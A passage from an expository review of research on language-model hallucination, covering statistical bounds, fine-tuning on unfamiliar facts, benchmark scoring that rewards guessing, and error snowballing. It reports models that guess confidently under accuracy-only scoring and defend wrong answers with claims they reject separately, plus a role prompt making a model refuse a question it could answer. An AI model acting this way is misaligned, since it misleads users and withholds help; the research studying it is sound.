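The bounds are also minimums. If a model gets 35% of birthdays wrong where the bound is 20%, the other 15 points could have any cause, including exposure bias. The theory also doesn't distinguish first errors from later ones. Kalai and colleagues suggest treating a biography as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods, so one false date counts the same as ten.

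One example from Kalai and colleagues even shows a benefit from longer output. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues attribute the error mainly to a poor model, since it receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as single letters.

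The account doesn't cover every kind of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to contradict a source it has been given, because a system could check each draft against the source and discard those that contradict it. The medical translator's errors are therefore outside the theory. The theory also doesn't explain invented references, for which chatbots had become notorious by 2023, because a published article usually appears in several indexes and on its authors' web pages, so few titles should occur only once in the training text. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store them all.

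### When the questions change

Kalai and colleagues list distribution shift as a further cause of errors, along with falsehoods in the training text and problems that are too hard to compute. By distribution shift, they mean domain shift. For example, the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may be rare in training text, and some models get it wrong. Their paper mentions exposure bias only in a list of causes taken from a survey.

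Domain shift can make the share of facts seen only once in the training text a poor guide to errors. The 20% figure for birthdays assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. If users ask mostly about their neighbours, the training text may have no relevant information for 90% of their questions, while the share of birthdays seen once is still 20%.

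Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, measured the effect of moving the questions forward in time. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, to propose a material's formula from its chemical elements, desired properties and crystal geometry. The training sets were all the same size, but the share of examples whose combination of elements occurred only once ranged from 0% to 100%. The researchers counted a formula that wasn't in the training data as a discovery if it matched the target material and as a hallucination if it didn't.

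For held-out materials from the same November 2024 database as the training data, more one-off combinations led the model to propose more new formulas, which increased both discoveries and hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala's theory predicts the rise in hallucinations but almost no discoveries, because it treats every unseen statement as equally unlikely to be true. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a class of plausible candidates to the theory. If each candidate has a 50% chance of being right, a model would average one hallucination for every discovery. If the chance is 10%, it would average nine.

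The result was different for materials that first appeared in the September 2025 version of the database. About 72% of them had a combination of elements that was absent from the training data, and their element frequencies differed from those in training about 13 times as much as the held-out materials' did. Between 98% and 99% of the model's proposals were new regardless of the training set, so that share had almost no room to increase. With more one-off combinations, the model produced more discoveries and fewer hallucinations, and the share of materials it identified within 16 attempts rose from 21.3% to 27.8%.

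So the same property of the training data was associated with more hallucination on familiar questions and less on unfamiliar ones. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that the theory relates facts seen once to what is missing from the source of the training data, and gives no guarantee about a different source. But the experiment is an imperfect test of arbitrary facts, because chemistry follows rules that a model can partly learn. Some of the "hallucinations" may also be real materials that meet the request but differ from the recorded answer.

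### Answering "I don't know"

A common objection to the title of Kalai and Vempala's paper is that a model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues agree. A program that has a database of answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else, never hallucinates. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining.

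The bound still holds for a model that abstains, because $\delta$ becomes large. Suppose the training text always gives a date, and a model gives the right date for the 80% of questions it has read about and says "I don't know" to the rest. All its answers are above the threshold, so answers above the threshold have 100% of the model's probability. They make up only 80% of the training text, where the other 20% of questions are also answered with dates. The difference, $\delta$, is 20%, which cancels the bound.

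This model is well calibrated in the everyday sense, because it is confident only when it is right. It is miscalibrated only in that it declines to answer more often than the writers of its training text did. Pretraining penalises that difference. Later training could in principle encourage the model to decline, though most evaluations reward guessing.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that, under Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions, any model that gives probability to statements outside its training text hallucinates with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone doesn't prevent this. To avoid hallucination, a model must therefore repeat what it has read or abstain. The result depends on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for arithmetic. Miao and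 Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, reduced hallucination in simulations by deliberately miscalibrating models to favour well-learned facts.

### Errors on facts the model knows

Models also give wrong answers to questions they can answer correctly, and missing information can't explain those errors. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They generated six answers to each trivia question, one by always taking the most probable token and five by random sampling. If the model was consistently right, they treated the fact as known. They then asked the question again after a short introduction, which either presented the user as a child with a school project or described two students taking a test and contained a few spelling mistakes.

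Some answers that had been right were now wrong, and the models were often confident in them. Simhi and colleagues measured confidence in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token, and set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the threshold, so a system that abstains when the model is unsure would miss them. For one Llama model, the confident errors under the two introductions overlapped by 27%, compared with less than 4% for randomly chosen errors, so the errors weren't random.

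These percentages are shares of the errors on known facts, so they don't measure how common such errors are in ordinary use. The story about the students may also have caused some of the mistakes. In it, Alice is the smarter of the two and Bob answers the questions, so a model could get them wrong by playing Bob convincingly. Exposure bias can't explain a wrong first token.

Failures to recall stored facts may be common in stronger models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models and distinguished facts that a model has not stored from facts it has stored but fails to recall. The most advanced models failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when they answered directly, and 11–12% when they could reason first. Failures of recall accounted for more than 70% of the errors made by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. That proportion must depend on the facts tested,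 and models would probably have stored far fewer birthdays from local obituaries.

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, examined the probabilities models give to the first token of an answer. They gave 3,000 short factual questions to each of nine models trained to follow instructions. For every wrong answer, they added up the probabilities of all the first tokens that could begin a correct one. In one example, the correct answer was St Basil's Cathedral. "Saint", "St" and "C" had a total probability of about 0.5, but the model wrote "Mos", the beginning of "Moscow", because its probability was 0.31 and none of the others exceeded 0.24.

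Yeom and colleagues called an error a commitment failure if correct first tokens had a total probability of at least 0.2. Such failures made up 16% of errors in the smallest models and 47% in the largest Llama model.

| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | Of these, first token also wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 2,751 | 453 (16%) | 81 (2.9%) |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 1,908 | 777 (41%) | 114 (6.0%) |
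| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 (3.3%) |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 (10.2%) |

The percentages are shares of all wrong answers. The larger models made fewer errors overall but more commitment failures, so the rising share isn't just a result of the shrinking total.

The main figures probably overstate how often the models had learned the answer. In about 80% of commitment failures, the model began with a correct token and then went wrong, as when it wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The high probability for "Adam" may have come from the singer's name. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge this problem and base their closer analysis on cases where the first token was also wrong, which are only 3–10% of all errors. Even in those cases, a probability of 0.2 is weak evidence that the model had learned the answer, as the Lyon example shows.

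The comparison with base models is more informative. When the first token was wrong, base models of every size gave it an average probability of about 0.3. In models trained to follow instructions, this average rose with size, from 0.31 in the smallest Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the Llama models. Greater size therefore made models much more confident in these wrong answers only when combined with later training.

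## The view that later training teaches models to guess

Yeom and colleagues' comparison with base models suggests that training after pretraining causes some hallucination. Developers turn a base model into a chatbot in stages. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of example questions and answers. It may teach the model to guess if those answers cover things the model did not learn in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. This may also teach the model to guess if a lucky guess scores higher than "I don't know".

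### Schulman's argument

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that fine-tuning can teach a model to hallucinate. According to the news site The Decoder, he described a pretrained model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, or network of linked facts, which fine-tuning teaches it to use. One training example might ask for the genre of Star Wars and give the answer "sci-fi". If the model already has that fact, it learns to report facts it has. Another example might ask for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, which is "Solo". A model that has never come across the film learns from this example to give a title without having the fact, even though the example's answer is true.

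Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, explained that a model shown an unfamiliar answer can memorise it, which helps with only that question, or generalise from it. Generalising is the purpose of fine-tuning, but here it teaches the model to make things up. The people who write the examples can't avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has. Using a stronger model to write them doesn't help either. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, because ChatGPT has facts that they lack. Goldberg added that they may also learn to decline questions they could have answered.

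The mismatch on this view is between the demonstrator's knowledge and the model's, whereas exposure bias is a mismatch between the prefixes in training and those in use. A gap in knowledge can therefore make even the first word of an answer wrong, which exposure bias can't. Schulman distinguished wrong guesses from errors in which a model continues its own earlier mistake.

Some readers of Goldberg's post objected that fine-tuning usually changes the whole network, so "Solo" would enter the knowledge graph and the model would simply have learned a new fact.

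### Learning unfamiliar facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model does learn such facts. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, and short questions about people, places and organisations. To find out what the model knew, they asked each question with ten different prompts and collected the most probable answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which happened for 36% of the questions. They classed another 24% as highly known because the most probable answer was right with every prompt.

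They then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of equal size with different mixtures of known and unknown facts, and tested them on other questions. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the examples, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and including them had made almost no difference to its accuracy on the test questions. After 50 passes it had memorised them all, and its accuracy on the test questions had fallen.

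| Facts used in fine-tuning | Accuracy on all test questions: early stop → 50 passes | Accuracy on highly known facts: early stop → 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% |
| Known with some prompts | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |

So after memorising only unknown facts, the model gave wrong answers to 44% of the questions that it had previously answered correctly with every prompt. Across all the mixtures, a straight-line formula predicted accuracy fairly well:

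$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, as fractions of the training set. If half the examples are unknown, learning them all should lower accuracy by about four points. In the experiment, accuracy with that mixture fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

Errors also increased on kinds of questions that were absent from fine-tuning. Learning unfamiliar facts about locations, for instance, could lead to more errors about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to answer without relying on what it knew.

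I think the result supports Schulman's warning better than his explanation. His argument concerns questions a model can't answer, but the largest losses were on questions it had been able to answer. These models also answered every question, so the experiment could not show a shift from abstaining to guessing. Memorising new facts may instead have interfered with old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding consistent with this. After a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become much more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model that has memorised that a certain village is in Hubbard County might then give "Hubbard County" as the answer to other questions.

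### The blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested Schulman's explanation more directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They changed the answers that accompanied unfamiliar questions in the training of Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and looked at how it answered new ones. They reasoned that a model that can't connect a question to its answer can still reduce its training loss by learning what kind of answer unfamiliar questions tend to have. They call this a "blind guess", meaning the single distribution of answers that gives the lowest total loss on the unfamiliar examples when used for every question.

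In one multiple-choice experiment, the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. In both experiments, the model usually favoured the right answer to new questions on familiar subjects. As the subjects became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second's approached 50% B and 50% C.

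Kang and colleagues then trained a model on trivia questions, replacing the answers to unfamiliar ones with "I don't know". The model said "I don't know" more often as new questions became less familiar. When they instead assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to training questions at random, the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning examples shape what a model does when it lacks an answer. It also weakens Goldberg's claim that supervised training can't teach a model to abstain at the right times because nobody knows what the model knows. Kang and colleagues addressed this by testing the base model first. Checking facts one by one is harder for long answers, where a paragraph may mix things the model knows with things it doesn't.

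Reinforcement learning had a similar effect, and whether the model guessed depended on the reward. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a guess with a chance $p$ of being right scores $5p - 3$ on average. In one version, abstaining also scored −3, so any guess with some chance of being right was better, and the model guessed at random on unfamiliar questions. In the other, abstaining scored 0, so guessing was better only if the model had more than a 60% chance of being right, and the model increasingly abstained.

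In practice the reward often comes from a second network, a reward model, which may also get the facts wrong. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on graded answers from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model independent of Llama, and it scored answers on unfamiliar subjects far too high. They trained another on graded answers from Llama 2 itself. Llama 2's answers on unfamiliar subjects were mostly false, so this reward model learned to score them low.

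| Training method | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on Llama 2's answers | 64% | 80% |

The percentages cover every claim in an answer, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from fewer first errors and how much from fewer later ones.

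### Exams with no penalty for wrong answers

Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, also favour guessing. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students facing hard exam questions. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a model with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and none by answering "I don't know". Guessing has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is above zero, so a model maximises its expected score by never abstaining.

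Now suppose each wrong answer costs $L$ points. A guess that is right with probability $p$ has an expected score of

$$p - L(1-p)$$

which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t = L/(1+L)$.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to guess | Expected score of a guess at 20% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | above 20% | 0 |
| 1 | above 50% | −0.6 |
| 3 | above 75% | −2.2 |
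| 9 | above 90% | −7.0 |

A test can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving $t$ points for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, a model should guess only when it is more than 75% confident.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reviewed ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards, mostly as they stood in mid-2025. Only WildBench, which uses language models to grade answers to real users' requests, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even on WildBench, an answer that doesn't help the user may get 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair answer with factual errors can get 5 or 6. SWE-bench, a programming test, scores an admission of uncertainty the same as faulty code.

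The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and gave no answer to the rest. o4-mini ranks higher by accuracy alone, but if each correct answer adds a point and each error subtracts one, it scores −56 per 100 questions, compared with −5 for GPT-5-mini.

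When the researchers told both models that errors carried no penalty and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than the other model, at 21.8% to 20.2%. It now answered nearly every question, and its correct answers rose by about 6 percentage points while its errors rose by 56. Only around one in ten of the extra answers was right, so its earlier abstentions had mostly been sensible.

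The paper therefore proposes what it calls an open rubric, in which each question includes the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. A model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. Developers could add these rubrics to existing benchmarks so that reducing hallucinations would no longer lower a model's main score.

To show the current conflict, the researchers tested a simple check on four models in February 2026. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. With no stated rubric, the check lowered accuracy but improved the score when each error was penalized by one point.

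| Model | Accuracy: without check → with check | Score with a penalty of 1: without check → with check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 |

With an open rubric, the check improved the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero. The improvement at zero is less impressive because, at that penalty, the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

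Even without the check, stating a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But when the stated penalty was 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, worse than if they had declined every question. They were overconfident even when told the penalty for an error. Changing the instructions is therefore not enough, though training with stated penalties might do more.

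The paper proves that accuracy scores reward guessing, but it doesn't show that any particular model guesses because its developer pursued those scores. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on SimpleQA, which is evidence that the incentive isn't decisive. The paper also notes that real users rarely state how confident they want a model to be, so a model that abstains well when given a rule may still misjudge whether to answer an ordinary question.

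### When a name seems familiar

Later training can also teach a model to decline to answer, and hallucinations may occur when that behaviour fails. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, by tracing how its features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts) affect one another and the output. They found a "can't answer" signal that is active by default. When a familiar name appears, features for known entities suppress that signal and the model answers.

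The researchers suggest that many hallucinations occur when this suppression happens by mistake. Suppose a chemist's name appears often in the training text, but her education is hardly mentioned. If a user asks where she studied, the familiar name may switch off the "can't answer" signal, and the model names a plausible university because it can't recall the real one. A completely unfamiliar name would have left the signal on. Hallucination would then be especially likely for subjects the model only partly knows. Kang and colleagues' account of blind guessing covers entirely unfamiliar questions, and they say that partly familiar ones need a better explanation.

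Gemma 2, a family of Google models, has similar signals. Strengthening them can make a chat model refuse questions about well-known subjects or invent details about unknown ones. The base model already had these signals, which suggests that chat training linked an existing measure of familiarity to refusal.

A prompt can change the default signal without changing what the model knows. In a 2025 example from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a model was told it was a preschool student. When asked for the square root of 27, it replied that this was a problem for grown-ups and suggested playing with blocks. Without that role, it correctly answered 3√3. The role had strengthened an "I don't know" feature. The signal can therefore be too strong when a model knows the answer, as well as too weak when it doesn't.

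### Base models hallucinate too

One objection is that models already make things up before this training, as the pretraining bound gives reason to expect. A reader of Goldberg's post raised another objection, citing InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions. In OpenAI's tests, versions with supervised fine-tuning hallucinated less than the base models, and less than versions that also had reinforcement learning. Another reader replied that the advantage over the versions with reinforcement learning was small and held only for the largest model.

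InstructGPT's results are weaker evidence against Schulman than they appear, because the test counted invented details in tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text. Goldberg's argument concerns questions a model must answer from memory, and he agrees that supervised training works well when the model has a text to rely on.

The better reply to the objection is that later training determines whether a model expresses its uncertainty. When a base model guesses a stranger's birthday, the user sees one date stated as fact, with no sign that the model gave the other dates about the same probability. Kang and colleagues started with the same base model each time, so their models had the same knowledge gaps from pretraining. Depending on the later examples or rewards, the models responded to those gaps by either inventing an answer or saying "I don't know".

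## Whether one false claim causes the next

Missing knowledge and training that rewards guessing can explain a first error. Exposure bias would mainly explain later errors, because it predicts that a model will make more mistakes after reading its own. The best-known evidence for this is in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), which found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often defended a wrong answer with false claims that the same models usually rejected in a separate conversation.

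### False support for a wrong answer

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and the answer was always yes. Another asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the answer was always no. The third listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another, which was never possible. Supporting a wrong answer therefore required a false factorisation, a senator who didn't meet both conditions, or a flight that wasn't on the list.

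GPT-4, for instance, answered that 9,791 was not prime and gave 13 and 751 as its factors. When the researchers asked it in a new conversation whether 9,791 was divisible by 13, and then by 751, it answered no both times.

| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false support it later rejected | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false support it later rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 82.0% | 96.6% | 88.4% | 94.3% |
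| Prime numbers | 67.8% | 36.9% | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 68.6% | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| Average | 60.1% | 67.4% | 83.4% | 87.0% |

The results behind the averages vary widely. ChatGPT rejected nearly all of its invented flights but little more than a third of its false factors. (The paper's count for ChatGPT's senators, 98 out of 153, is 64%, not the printed 68.6%. This correction would lower ChatGPT's average to about 66%.) The right answer to every check on the prime numbers was no, so a model inclined to say no would have seemed to recognise its mistakes. ChatGPT plainly wasn't inclined to say no, but GPT-4 might have been.

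The first error came before either model had done any reasoning. GPT-4's first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of its answers, and ChatGPT's in 98.40%. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token. If some standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, that isn't enough to decide whether a large number is prime or whether a large network of flights connects two cities. The models had to guess, and the only text they had been given was the user's question, so exposure bias can't explain the guess.

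Missing knowledge can't explain most of these errors either. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, ChatGPT's error rate fell from 60% to 9% and GPT-4's from 83% to 4%, and both models answered every senator question correctly. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models answer first and explain later because people usually do.

The false factorisation clearly depends on the earlier wrong answer, since there would have been no factors to give after a "Yes". But a person could easily have written "No, 9,791 is not a prime number. It can be factored into", and two numbers would be the natural continuation whoever wrote it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to exposure bias without comparing a model's own "No" with a "No" written by someone else. Their result fits at least as well with the view that a model treats its own text as evidence.

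Reasoning before answering did not remove the effect. When GPT-4 worked step by step, it gave only 58 wrong answers, but 55 of them still contained a false claim that it rejected when asked about it separately. In one attempt at the flight problem, ChatGPT listed three flights out of a city that had only two, then relied on the invented flight in its next step.

Some writers make a stronger claim. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a factual error at step $t_0$ shifts the context away from the training distribution, so that at a later step $t$

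$$P(\text{error at } t \mid \text{error at } t_0) \;\ge\; P(\text{error at } t) + \Delta(t - t_0)$$

where $\Delta$ is the added risk. It goes on to say that the model has no mechanism for detecting or correcting the drift. GPT-4's replies count against the part about detection, at least in a fresh conversation. The inequality could also be true without any error causing another. If a model knows little about a subject, it will get many things about that subject wrong, and one error will then predict the next. To find out whether the first error does any harm, someone has to change it and see what happens to the rest of the answer.

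### Correcting the first error

Sadi and colleagues did this with 200 questions from SimpleQA and three chat models: GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and the much smaller ALLaM-2-7B. Qwen reasons in writing before it answers. They looked for answers that stated a wrong fact and then built at least one further claim on it. After dropping answers that hedged or refused, they had 111 left, 72 of them from ALLaM.

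One question was who developed Japan's first arc lamp. GPT-OSS-120B named the wrong engineer, then added an employer and a city where he had demonstrated the lamp. The researchers cut the answer off at the name, replaced it with the correct one, Ichisuke Fujioka, and had the model continue from there. They also tried a plausible but wrong name, Shoichi Tanaka. Two annotators, who didn't know which version they were reading, then counted the later claims that the reference contradicted or didn't support.

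With the correct fact in place, the share of answers containing a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, and the average number of false or unsupported claims fell from 1.70 to 0.75. The new continuations were about as long as the old ones, so shorter output doesn't explain the drop. Taken alone, this looks like strong evidence that the first error caused many of the later ones.

But the different wrong fact worked just as well as the correct one. Among the 97 answers that the models continued in both versions, 45% had a later error after the correct fact and 39% after the wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A rough 95% interval based on the paper's counts runs from 18 percentage points more answers with later errors after the correct fact to 5 points fewer, so the correct fact probably didn't reduce later errors much more than the wrong one did.

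The models also didn't know the answers, giving the right one in only 2 of 111 cases when asked for the fact on its own. So they were not supporting a false claim that they knew enough to reject, as GPT-4 seems to have done with its factors. If a model doesn't know who built the lamp, it probably doesn't know where Fujioka worked either, and giving it the correct name helps little. The later errors may be further guesses about the same obscure subject.

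Sadi and colleagues suggest two reasons why any replacement helped. A new name may break up a chain of elaboration that the old one supported, or some of the later claims may have been separate inventions that the model happened not to repeat. The second is a serious possibility because of how they chose the answers. They selected answers in which the model had built further claims on a mistake, and nearly all of these contained at least one later error. A fresh continuation would tend to look better even if the name made no difference, just as students chosen for a bad exam result tend to do better on the next exam. Rewording the same wrong fact and regenerating the rest would show how much of the improvement comes from this selection.

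Zhang and colleagues chose problems that their models could solve or check, while Sadi and colleagues chose facts that their models almost never knew. The natural next experiment is to correct first errors on questions that a model answers correctly when asked separately. ALLaM's large share of the sample is another reason to run a new experiment. For Qwen3.6, later errors appeared in 3 of 14 answers after the correct fact and 7 of 14 after the wrong one. This hints that starting from the correct fact helps, but there are far too few answers to establish it.

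### Falsehoods that someone else wrote

Sadi and colleagues' other experiment tested whether a model's design affects how it handles a false statement already in its prefix. They compared two families of models trained on the same text, Pythia and Mamba. Pythia models are transformers, so they can use attention to look up any earlier token directly. Mamba models are state-space models, which instead carry forward a running summary of the text.

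The researchers first asked the largest model in each family 200 SimpleQA questions with no helpful text. Each got three right, and there were 182 that both got wrong. Removing attention made no visible difference to first errors, though both models did so badly that a small difference would have been hard to see.

It greatly affected how often the models repeated falsehoods that the researchers had planted among true statements. The rates for 111 facts in 31-line texts were as follows.

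| Pythia / Mamba size | Pythia, all facts | Mamba, all facts | Pythia, facts both knew | Mamba, facts both knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M / 370M | 95% | 51% | 92% | 32% |
| 1B / 790M | 97% | 71% | 94% | 51% |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 96% | 29% | 97% | 26% |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 95% | 76% | 95% | 75% |

When a Mamba model didn't repeat the falsehood, it usually gave the true answer. To check whether the models had read the planted line, the researchers also planted true statements of facts that the models didn't know. Mamba-790M picked up 14 out of 14, and Mamba-2.8B 7 out of 8. But the two Mamba models with the lowest rates in the table picked up a smaller share, 43 out of 57 for the 370M model and 4 out of 6 for the 1.4B one. Giving the true answer also went against the prompt, which asked for answers from the text alone.

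Even so, how reliably a model repeats a falsehood that a person wrote seems to depend on the type of network. However, the experiment used base models with at most 3 billion parameters, and it tested whether they repeated a falsehood when asked about it, not whether the falsehood led them to invent new ones.

### Why false claims come late in long answers

People who believe that errors compound often point out that long answers become less accurate as they go on. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, confirmed this pattern for GPT-4o. They asked it for biographies of 183 people and automatically checked each claim against Wikipedia and then Google, a procedure that agreed with human annotators 89% of the time. About 94.5% of claims were correct in 100-word biographies, 92.2% in 200-word biographies, and 90.5% in 500-word biographies.

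That is a small decline in the average, but the added text is worse than the average suggests. If a 500-word biography began with the 100-word one, the remaining 400 words would have an error rate of about 10.5%, nearly twice the 5.5% rate in the first 100.

Zhao and colleagues considered three explanations. In error propagation, earlier false claims cause later ones. In the long-context explanation, the cause is the growing amount of text the model has to take into account, whether or not that text is true. The third is exhaustion of known facts: a model gives the facts it has the highest confidence in when asked for a short answer, and has to use others in a longer one.

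To test for error propagation, they marked each claim in a biography 0 if it was supported and 1 if it wasn't, and measured how well each mark predicted the one $k$ places later. If $d_t$ is the mark of claim $t$ minus the average mark in that biography, the correlation for a biography of $N$ claims is

$$r_k = \frac{d_1 d_{1+k} + d_2 d_{2+k} + \dots + d_{N-k}\, d_N}{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_N^2}$$

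This correlation was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims ($r_1$) and not distinguishable from zero for claims further apart. For a long series of this kind, $r_1$ is roughly the error rate after a false claim minus the error rate after a true one, so a claim was about 10 percentage points more likely to be false if the previous one was. Because the formula subtracts each biography's average, a biography with many errors throughout doesn't raise the correlation.

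They then replaced the facts in the opening sentence of each biography with false ones and had GPT-4o write the rest. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943.

| Opening sentence | Correct claims in the first sentence | In the second sentence | In everything after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| As GPT-4o wrote it | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| With facts changed | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

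The altered opening did almost no damage to what followed. This is good evidence against a general drift in which any error makes the whole continuation less reliable. It is weaker evidence about errors that other claims depend on. Little in an account of Ford's films depends on his birth date, whereas a great deal follows from the claim that Sydney is Australia's capital. Most claims in the altered sentences were also still true.

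To test the effect of length, Zhao and colleagues asked for a section on the person's early or personal life, followed by a 200-word section on their career. They lengthened the first section from about 100 words to over 400 and checked only the career section, whose accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) did find a limited effect of length in tasks like matrix multiplication, where a program can check every entry. They also found that errors in the prefix led to later errors in these tasks.

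To test for exhaustion of known facts, they compared 400 words on one topic with 400 words divided equally between two. The text covering two topics was more accurate for every pair they tried. With early life and career, for example, GPT-4o's accuracy was 88.3% when it wrote 200 words on each and 86.0% when it wrote 400 on each. They concluded that exhaustion is the main cause of the decline in accuracy.

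Error propagation within a topic would also produce the result of the topic comparison, because an error about someone's childhood is more likely to affect another claim about their childhood than one about their career. The conclusion therefore depends on the weak correlation and the altered openings, which tested propagation directly. All of these experiments used a single model.

One of the paper's examples is hard to explain by exhaustion. In a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrote that he was chief justice in Andhra Pradesh from February 2010. In the 200-word version, it wrote that he rose to the post in 2009, which Zhao and colleagues mark as wrong. The model could evidently produce the right date, so the longer answer seems to have gone wrong because the model failed to recall it, not because it had run out of reliable facts.

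Running out of true answers is easier to observe when a prompt asks for more items than exist. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, had several families of open models continue lists with openings such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", when the rings have only five. Within a single list, the models tended to move from correct items to invented ones and then to repetition. Larger models repeated themselves less and invented more. In lists about people who didn't exist, the share of invented items rose from about 15% in Pythia models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. When a model has no true answers left, its inventions can be explained without an earlier error.

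### The ends of summaries

Errors late in a summary are harder to explain by exhaustion, because the document being summarised supplies the facts. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, had four models summarise documents of up to 8,000 tokens, divided each summary into five equal parts and scored how well the document supported the claims in each part. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote long summaries of the longest Wikipedia texts, the score fell from 0.76 in the first part to 0.61 in the last. The pattern also appeared in summaries of scientific papers and government reports.

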